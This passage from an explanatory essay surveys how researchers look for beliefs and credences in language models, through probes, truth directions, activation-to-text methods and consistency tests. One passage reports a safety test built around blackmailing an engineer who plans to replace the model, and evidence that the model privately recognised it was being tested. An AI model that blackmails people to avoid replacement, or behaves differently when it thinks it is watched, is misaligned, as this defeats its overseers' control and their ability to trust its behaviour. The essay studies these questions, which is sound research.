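| Norm of truth, in Hofweber and colleagues | Its internal states are supposed to be true | No after pretraining alone, possibly after training for truthfulness | Possibly, if training or perception ties its states to the truth |
| Chalmers's quasi-belief | Its behaviour is interpretable as believing | Yes, where it is consistent | Yes, where it is consistent |

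## What do interpretability researchers measure when they look for beliefs?

A representationalist wants to know whether anything inside a model marks some statements as true and others as false, and whether that mark affects what the model writes. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what models do by examining their activations and weights, have spent several years looking for such a mark. But they use "belief" for different kinds of results. It can mean a probe's score for one statement, a set of probabilities about whatever is producing a text, or an English description of a pattern of activations.

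### Truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early probe for truth. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, roughly half of them true. One false statement was "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran each statement through OPT 6.7b, an early model from Facebook, and recorded its activations at a chosen layer, one of the successive stages of the network's calculation. Researchers usually take the activations at the last word, because the network can't have combined information from the whole sentence before then.

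The probe was a small separate network that received the activations but not the statement, and produced a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted only the probe, to bring this number close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about particular subjects. Their probes did well, which suggested that the model represented truth in general and that a probe could read its beliefs.

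Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. On the same six subjects, the probes classified between 69 and 88 per cent of the statements correctly. Very few of the original statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

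| Layer of LLaMA 30b | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Before the extra training, the probes did worse than chance on the negated facts, as they would if they often gave a sentence and its negation similar scores. The extra training included the original version of every negated fact in the test, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but it brought the probes only slightly above chance.

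Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It may learn to recognise grass, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. A truth probe is especially prone to this mistake because researchers can train it only on statements they can confidently label, which excludes "France is hexagonal" or a disputed claim about the minimum wage. Among uncontroversial statements, the true ones are mostly also the ones that people believe, that textbooks contain and that anyone can check online, so a probe that detected any of these properties would score well. Only other statements, such as popular misconceptions, would show which property it had learned, and those are the cases where we most want to know what the model believes.

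A probe's score may not be the model's credence, even if the probe is accurate. Suppose your uncle is reliably wrong about which shares will rise. You could make good forecasts by reversing his advice. Your forecasts would depend entirely on what he told you, but they would not be his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe is trained to get the right answer from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses them in that way.

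### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find beliefs without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If a model represents one of these as true, it should represent the other as false, so the probe's scores for the two should add up to 1. Writing p⁺ for the score of the statement and p⁻ for the score of its negation, training tries to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

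(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the scores add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe score every sentence 0.5. The right-hand term prevents this by penalising the probe unless one of the scores is close to 0. Two scores of 0.5 give a total penalty of 0.25, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.16, and scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, even when the model is uncertain. At best, the method shows which statements the model treats as true, but not how confident it is.

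The method Burns and colleagues used often classified more than 80 per cent of statements correctly, slightly more than the models did when asked directly. This suggested that a model might represent a statement as true while writing that it was false. Accuracy was lower, at 62.1 per cent, for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. Fifty is the lowest possible score, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers can choose whichever fits better. At the last layer, the probe gave the sentences without "not" an average of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04. These scores satisfy both parts of the formula almost perfectly, but the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and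 colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but that adjustment didn't work here. The failure shows that a probe can satisfy the consistency condition without measuring truth, but it doesn't overturn Burns and colleagues' figures, because their pairs were mostly longer texts, such as film reviews.

Even if better adjustments could hide the word "not", consistency alone couldn't pick out truth, because many other properties obey the same rule. For example, the probability that a statement is true *and* commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false *or* not commonly believed, also equals 1.

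### Truth directions in newer work

Researchers have since moved from asking whether a probe works to asking where in a model it works. A pattern of activations can be treated as a point in a space, as Churchland did. A truth direction is then a line in that space along which true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark argued that large enough models have such directions. But they also found that the direction could differ between statements about cities and negated statements about the same cities.

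Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a proposal by Bürger and colleagues that could explain why probes fail on negated sentences. Models may have two directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily pick up both, and would then make errors on negated ones.

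More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found truth directions that held up across logical transformations such as negation, but only in the more capable models. Simple probes were enough to find these directions. The study didn't test whether the models use them when they answer, and it includes the caveat that the probes may not be measuring truth at all.

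Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that truth directions vary a good deal within a single model. They appear in earlier layers for factual questions and in later ones for questions that need reasoning, and probes do better at some levels of difficulty than at others. Instructing the model to judge whether statements are correct also changed the directions and how well a probe worked on new material.

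The effect of instructions could mean that probes are poor instruments, or that instructions change what there is to measure. A model asked to judge a statement may work out whether it is true, which it need not do when the same sentence appears in a story. In either case, a probe's score applies to the model while it is processing a particular prompt. To attribute a standing belief to the model, a researcher has to show that the result holds for other prompts too.

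### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation is enough like a belief to be called one. Each criterion is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it should be roughly consistent, give the same result when a sentence is reworded, and work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
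- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

We can apply these criteria to the probe for layer 56 in the table above. It does fairly well on accuracy, with 82.1 per cent on scientific facts, a subject it hadn't seen in training. It fails on coherence because it got only 37.3 per cent of the negated facts right. If it gave "The earth orbits the sun" a score of 0.9 and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" a score of 0.8, for example, we couldn't tell which the model believed.

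The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Probes for the same layer carried over to new subjects reasonably well, classifying 73 per cent of statements correctly when the new subject was animals and 88 per cent when it was cities, but only for affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't test use, because they never altered the activations to see whether the model's output would change. The probe found something informative in LLaMA's activations, but there is little reason to call it LLaMA's belief.

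The model could still have beliefs that this probe missed. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein think each criterion is too weak by itself, but that a representation meeting all four would be a good candidate for belief.

Uniformity is the most debatable criterion because it partly concerns what is convenient for researchers. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and it would be odd to deny that it has beliefs just because they are hard to read. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They would also allow the representation to move between layers if researchers could predict where to look. For instance, a network might assess A and B separately, then combine the results in a later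 layer to assess "A and B". The variation between layers that Poulis and colleagues found is therefore compatible with uniformity if researchers can find the rule behind it.

### Changing activations to test use

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a statement such as "Paris is in France", asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". They then ran the same prompt but shifted the activations along the direction they had found, from true towards false. If this shift consistently makes the model call true statements false, and the opposite shift makes it call false statements true, that is evidence that the model was using the direction.

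Even with this result, the direction might affect only the model's choice between the words "True" and "False". A more demanding test would use a task that doesn't mention truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it would give some temporary protection, the model seems to have been relying on the claim about umbrellas. If it answers "apple" or produces gibberish, the researcher might only have disrupted the model's computation.

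This kind of test is easier when we know exactly what a representation is for. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". In the Othello model, changing a black tile to a white one on the internal board should change which moves the model makes, and it does. But a belief's effects also depend on the system's goals. A model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but will write something different. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think that nobody has a comprehensive test for use yet.

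### Belief states in the Bayesian sense

The four criteria apply to a model at one moment. They don't cover how its beliefs should change when it learns something, which is the main subject of Bayesian theories. According to the standard Bayesian rule, when you learn that E is true, your new credence in any claim should equal your previous credence in it on the assumption that E is true.

Engineers and statisticians apply this rule to processes they can't observe directly. They use "belief state" to mean a list of probabilities, one for each condition the process might be in, given everything they have observed.

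Imagine a machine that prints the letters H and T and has two hidden modes. In its fair mode it prints H half the time, and in its biased mode it prints H nine times out of ten. After each letter, it stays in the same mode with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. You start with a probability of 0.5 for each mode, and the machine prints H. The update has two steps:

- **Take account of the letter.** The probability that the machine was in the biased mode and printed H is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For the fair mode it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that it was in the biased mode is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.643.
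- **Allow for a switch.** The probability that it is in the biased mode now is 0.643 × 0.8 + 0.357 × 0.2, or about 0.586.

Your belief state has moved from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.586, 0.414), and the probability that the next letter is H has risen from 0.70 to about 0.73. Each sequence of letters leads to a point on the line between certainty about one mode and certainty about the other. With three modes, the points would lie in a triangle. Anyone who knows the machine's rules can calculate the pattern of points in advance.

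Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer trained on text from a process like this receives only the letters, not the modes. But a simple linear calculation can recover the expected pattern from its activations, so the activations encode a probability for each hidden mode. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same result for recurrent networks, an older design. It also interprets attention, the operation that moves information from one token to another, as a step in building up these probabilities.

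Shai and colleagues argue that if a network trained only to predict the next token does so as well as possible, it must represent the probabilities of whole sequences of future tokens. Two texts may make the same next token equally likely but call for different predictions later, so a network that treated them alike would eventually make worse predictions.

This is strong evidence that training can produce something like Bayesian updating, but a belief state, unlike an everyday belief, is about whatever produces the text, not whether the text is true. When a model reads a story in which Lyon is the capital of France, the hidden fact that helps predict the text is that the author is writing that kind of story. A good predictor would give this a high probability and expect the embassies to be in Lyon, while a person could follow the same story and still believe that the capital is Paris.

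Predicting text can require representing the facts when the text depends on them. In a list of Othello moves, the position on the board is the hidden condition that determines which moves can come next, so a model that predicts the moves has to represent the game correctly. Even then, the probabilities alone aren't a belief in the ordinary sense, because an ordinary belief also combines with desires to produce action. Researchers can check for the patterns because they know the rules that generated the text, but nobody has a list of the hidden conditions behind everything people write on the internet.

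### Thought logging

Probes and belief states each cover a small part of what we might want to know about a model. The thought log that Chalmers proposes is much more ambitious. For a model playing chess, a few lines of it might read:

- Goal: I win this game.
- Judgment, with credence 0.8: if I move my queen to f8, I will win.
- Goal: I move my queen to f8.
- Action: I move my queen to f8.

A more elaborate log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and what mechanism in the network produced each one.

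A log of standing beliefs could never be complete, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes. A practical reason to favour active judgments is that recording them could distinguish a network that stores an "or" statement as a separate item from one that works it out from its parts when asked. A list of standing beliefs would describe both networks in the same way.

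Current methods fall short of this goal in several ways. A thought log has to include thoughts that nobody expected, but researchers normally have to choose a proposition before they can train a probe for it. Methods for finding and editing single facts have the same limitation. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress by training separate probes for names, for countries and for the link between a name and a country. Together, these probes can produce a proposition that nobody had specified beforehand, such as "Greg lives in Italy", but they work only for a few kinds of statement about a small imaginary world.

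Other methods produce long lists of concepts that researchers didn't specify in advance. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, only about a hundred of which were active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

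Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which lists concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present this as preliminary work.

Researchers can know which concepts are active in a model without knowing what proposition it represents. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A model that represents members of some group being refused loans might believe that this happens, want it to happen, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Current probes are designed to detect something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend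 them to goals.

A model's written reasoning is too unreliable and incomplete to serve as a record of its thoughts, even though it comes in whole sentences and often states goals and probabilities.

### Translating activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a way to turn activations into sentences. They started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy receives the activations at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that a description good enough to rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them.

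They score the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Descriptions can score well without being true or even readable. They were readable mainly because the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of texts and penalized writing that drifted too far.

The descriptions can help explain what a model does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 saw instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a request for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the result to shift the model's own activations.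 Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random shift. This tests whether the model uses the information about the reward, because the edit changed only that part of the text. A similar edit, meant to make Claude end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked only about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many falsehoods. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about a text's broad theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes and checking important conclusions by other methods.

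This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for beliefs. A thought log needs specific propositions, and the descriptions get these wrong more often than themes such as "the text is about Korean history." The error rates also come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Reading the text doesn't show what the model was thinking, so claims about that could be more or less reliable.

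The researchers faced this problem when they tried to find out whether Claude believed it was being tested. In one safety test, Claude learns that Kyle, an engineer who plans to replace it, is having an affair. Claude didn't blackmail him, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that the situation was a test, but the descriptions of its activations did. Nobody can observe directly what Claude believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when it should. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

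The results are good evidence that the idea of being tested can be active in a model that doesn't mention it, but weaker evidence of belief. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the model as aware of the test if even one of the 50 descriptions showed awareness. This measure wouldn't distinguish someone who briefly suspects a phone call is a prank, then dismisses the thought, from someone who is sure of it.

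Methods for looking inside a model are becoming more important because models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Partly for this reason, the interpretability team now gives less priority to its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, and more to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also now considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor activations directly.

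### Testing behaviour in different contexts

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't use current tools to identify beliefs from activations alone. Researchers usually start with a list of what beliefs do, find an internal state that does those things, and conclude that it is a belief. Friedman and Duede think this method is fragile because states other than beliefs can do the same things.

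Their main example is acceptance, a state described by the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not you believe it. A builder who would lose money by underestimating a job may plan as though it will cost the highest figure quoted, while believing it will probably cost less. Acceptance of this kind guides action, fits with the rest of the plan and can concern any subject. An internal state in a model that worked like this could do well on coherence, uniformity and use. It would also do well on accuracy if what the model accepted was usually true.

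Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. We could find out what the builder believes by asking for a friendly bet on the final cost, or by removing the penalty for underestimating. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences involves no such change in the stakes. It would also be hard to tell from such a probe whether a model's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones.

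Results can also depend on the labels researchers choose. In the Othello studies, they depended heavily on whether researchers looked for "black" and "white" squares or for "mine" and "yours". Researchers who look only for familiar human categories may find rough matches and miss the categories the model uses. The same could happen with truth, since the label "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the sentences labelled "true".

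Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish, which change their own electrical signals to avoid jamming one another's. Researchers had studied this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to realise that prey produce much narrower signals, and when they tried these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models' behaviour across many kinds of conversation while varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the text in the context window. They would still examine activations, but would use the behaviour to decide what to look for.

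Their objection is strongest against a probe tested on one list of sentences, and weaker when researchers vary the situation and measure what happens inside the model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did by making their tests more realistic. A better experiment on acceptance could combine the two approaches by changing the evidence for a claim while keeping the stakes the same, then changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and measuring how each change affects the probe's score and the model's choices. If only the evidence affects the score, but both affect the choices, the probe is more likely to have found something like a belief.

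Researchers also need internal measurements to interpret behavioural tests. If Claude took the situation to be a test when it decided not to blackmail Kyle, its decision may show only how it behaves in tests, not what it would do in a real office.

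## Do a model's stated probabilities and decisions reflect one degree of belief?

Outsiders usually can't examine a commercial model's activations, but anyone can ask it how likely something is and then see what it decides. If the model has a degree of belief, its answers and decisions should be consistent with each other. To check whether they are, researchers need a way to measure that degree of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object to all three common methods.

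The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask for it. A researcher asks how confident the model is that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* and, if the answer is 75 per cent, records a credence of 0.75. But the software draws each token at random, so another try could have produced a different figure, and nothing guarantees that the recorded one matches the model's degree of belief.

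Researchers can also ask many times. If a model names Fincher in 95 out of 100 separate conversations, they infer a credence of about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer about 0.4. These counts depend partly on settings that the user chooses. One of them is the temperature, T, which controls how predictable the model's choice of tokens is. The network gives each possible token a score, x, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

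P(tokenₖ) = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Suppose only two answers are possible, and at a temperature of 1 the model answers "Fincher" 75 per cent of the time, three times as often as "Coppola". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, so the model answers "Fincher" nine times as often as "Coppola", or 90 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the figure from 75 to 63 per cent. It would be odd to say that a user who changes the temperature has changed the model's opinion about the film.

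Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by setting the temperature to 1, as is usual in training, and letting the software draw from all the tokens. Even with these settings, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. A person who is 60 per cent sure that Fincher directed the film may well name him every time they are asked.

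Researchers who can see a model's output probabilities don't need to sample its answers. They give the model the claim, ask "True or False?", and treat the probability of the token "True" as its credence. But this is the probability that the model will output a particular token, which may not match its degree of belief in the proposition.

### From tokens to a proposition

Suppose a user asks "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

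| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "yes" | 0.10 |
| "Absolutely" | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.08 |

The 0.55 for "Yes" can't be the credence, because "yes" and "Absolutely" give the same answer. The three add up to 0.70. The same method gives a credence of 0.10 that Fincher did *not* direct the film, but the two credences should add up to 1. We can fix this by dividing by the total for both answers, as Hofweber and colleagues do in their definition of credence. That gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875.

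Keeling and Street reject this solution too, because it ignores "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does. If we count "Probably" as a yes, the credence is 0.82/0.92, or about 0.89. If we take it to express a credence of 0.7, the result is (0.70 + 0.12 × 0.7)/0.92, or about 0.85. The model's probability of using a word and the confidence that the word expresses are on different scales, with no obvious way to combine them. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, and researchers have no principled reason to prefer one wording.

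The last three figures in this example are close, so the choice between them would rarely matter. The choice matters more when a model assigns much of its probability to hedged answers, as it might when unsure.

Keeling and Street conclude that models may have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual methods might not measure them. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, avoids the issue by defining a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it gives when asked, without assuming that they correspond to anything inside it. Keeling and Street think most researchers mean more than that, because they want models to report their confidence honestly. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the claims it rates as 80 per cent likely are true. It could achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated person, without reporting any confidence of its own.

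Economists often define a person's degrees of belief as the probabilities that best fit their choices. On that view, one report of confidence is weak evidence of a degree of belief, so researchers should look for consistency across many answers and decisions.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Some rules for consistent probabilities apply regardless of what anyone wants. For example, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2024 study by Zhu and Griffiths as evidence that models' stated probabilities break such rules.

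*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) gives a particularly bad example. A model estimated the chances that a quantity, z, would fall within various ranges:

- from −1 up to 0: 0.4000
- from 0 up to 1: 0.3833
- from −1 up to 1: 0.8167

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. Anyone who trades at such prices can lose money whatever happens. If the model bought and sold tickets that pay a dollar when z falls in a given range, and priced them at its own probabilities, you could buy the two narrow tickets from it for a total of 78.33 cents and sell it the wide one for 81.67 cents. If z fell between −1 and 1, one of your tickets would pay a dollar, which you would owe the model. Otherwise no ticket would pay, so you would keep 3.34 cents either way.

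A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The loss here is small, and changing each of the three probabilities by about 1.1 percentage points would prevent it, but an agent that traded on such estimates all day could lose a lot. The three probabilities also can't all be accurate reports of one coherent set of credences. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since someone who is certain of a single outcome is coherent but may be wrong.

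How coherent a model seems depends on how researchers question it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from different conversations often broke the rules of probability, but that the stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. A model can read its earlier answers in the same conversation and choose later ones to match, so this may show only that it can stay consistent with what it has already said. Larger models also seem more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites findings that they break rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

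### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

A model's probabilities should also change in the right way when it receives new information. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this on seven models using records of people who might have diabetes. They gave a model some of a person's measurements, such as glucose level, and used its output probabilities to estimate the probability it assigned to diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and estimated that probability again.

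They also measured the probability the model assigned to the new measurements if the person had diabetes and if the person didn't, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. Suppose the model starts with a 0.3 probability that the person has diabetes, and assigns the new measurements a probability of 0.4 if the person has diabetes and 0.2 if not. Its new probability of diabetes should be (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.46.

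Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, typically missed its own targets by about 24 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 50. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis worse after it saw the extra measurements.

Pal and colleagues asked for one-letter answers, which may have made the task harder. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that models updated badly when they didn't reason first. But a model that breaks Bayes' rule doesn't always make worse decisions. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities already described the world poorly, in which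 case exact calculation only carries the errors forward.

The diabetes results were the opposite, since the calculated probability usually predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own. Together, the two studies suggest that a model often doesn't base its next answer only on the numbers it reports, and that this can make the answer better or worse.

### Bets and diagnoses

If a degree of belief is supposed to guide action, a model should bet in line with its forecasts. Pal and colleagues took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured a model's probability for each event, then told it the market's probability and asked it to place a bet that would maximise a stated payoff. A model that gives an event a probability of 70 per cent should bet on it when the market's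 probability is 50 per cent.

The models often bet against their own forecasts. In the best case, only 79 per cent of a model's bets matched its forecasts, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they weren't just bad at the arithmetic. The bets weren't random either, because a model tended to bet on the same side under two different payoff rules. The researchers had told the models that the market was fair, which gave the models a reason to trust its price over their own estimates. That could explain small bets or no bets, but not bets against their forecasts.

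Another of their tests gave very different results depending on how they measured confidence. They told a model that its answer to a question was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. They scored this from −1, for a model that does the reverse, to 1, for one that does it perfectly. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when they measured its confidence by repeated sampling, but −0.89 when they used output probabilities, as though it gave up its most confident answers most readily. At least one of the two methods must have been a poor measure of whatever made Llama keep its answers.

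*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when models could decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent confident. The models' stated confidence could have helped them decide when to decline, but they mostly didn't use it and kept answering when the penalties were high.

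Experiments like these have to assume that the model pursues the goals the researchers gave it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests that don't need this assumption. They gave models information about patients and asked them, in separate conversations, to state the probability of a condition and to decide whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

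One test is whether the stated probability reflects all the model's relevant information about the patient's condition. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of having a condition, then diagnoses only some of them with it. If 45 per cent of those it diagnosed have the condition and only 20 per cent of the rest do, its decisions contain information that its probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say". The other test is whether the model's decisions shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

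Both tests covered four medical tasks, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model failed the first test, though usually by a modest amount. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. For two of the others, the true reduction could have been zero. Results on the second test were better. Decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations, and clearly went against it only for Llama on the fever task.

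The models did worse at keeping their probabilities consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.4 probability of having a certain symptom, and puts the probability of illness at 0.5 with the symptom and 0.1 without it. If it doesn't know whether the patient has the symptom, its probability of illness should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26. The models' answers to questions like these were often inconsistent, and the models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities were not always the most consistent. So a model might act on a stated probability that doesn't fit with its others.

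### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

These studies mostly compare one answer with another. If the answers disagree, it is hard to tell whether the model has no degree of belief or has one that each answer reports imperfectly. Smolin and Wilder suppose that, for each case, the model's degree of belief is a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that every answer reflects z with some noise. If they are right, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

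For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. The numbers α and β differ for each kind of decision. Together they set a threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to choose yes or no. A larger β makes the model's behaviour change more sharply around that threshold.

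For example, if the threshold is one third and β is 4, the model chooses yes 94 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 6 per cent when z is 0.2. If β is 1 instead, the figures are 67 and 33 per cent, so the same change in belief affects the model's choices much less. Smolin and Wilder assume that when the question asks for a probability, the model's answers are scattered around z.

The formula had to be restricted because a sufficiently flexible one could encode any behaviour in a single number whose digits list the answers. β is therefore required to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act on it.

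They tested nine models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The cases came from three areas:

- **Medicine:** the model read a patient's profile and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** it read the transcript of a game and decided whether to vote out a player who might secretly be a werewolf.
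- **Social science:** it read about a survey experiment and predicted which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

Each area had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 questions about every case. One question asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to choose among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for decisions. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. They then used the probability answers to predict the decisions, and vice versa, in cases they had set aside.

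The predictions worked well for the most capable models. For pairs of cases, they ranked the model's answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and they accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also tried using two hidden numbers for each case and replacing the formula with more flexible curves, but neither made a detectable difference.

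A formula fitted to one kind of question might only capture the model's habits with that kind of question. To rule this out, Smolin and Wilder left out one kind of question, such as bets, when fitting the formula, and then used it to predict the model's answers to those questions. They did the same with whole subject areas, such as medicine. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even when both the kind of question and the subject area were new, but became much less accurate for weaker models.

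They also checked how much an observer could learn from the numerical probability alone. For the best models, this probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of an estimate based on all the other answers. Keeling and Street are right that chance affects any single report, but the effect seems small for these models and questions.

### The same decision in three forms

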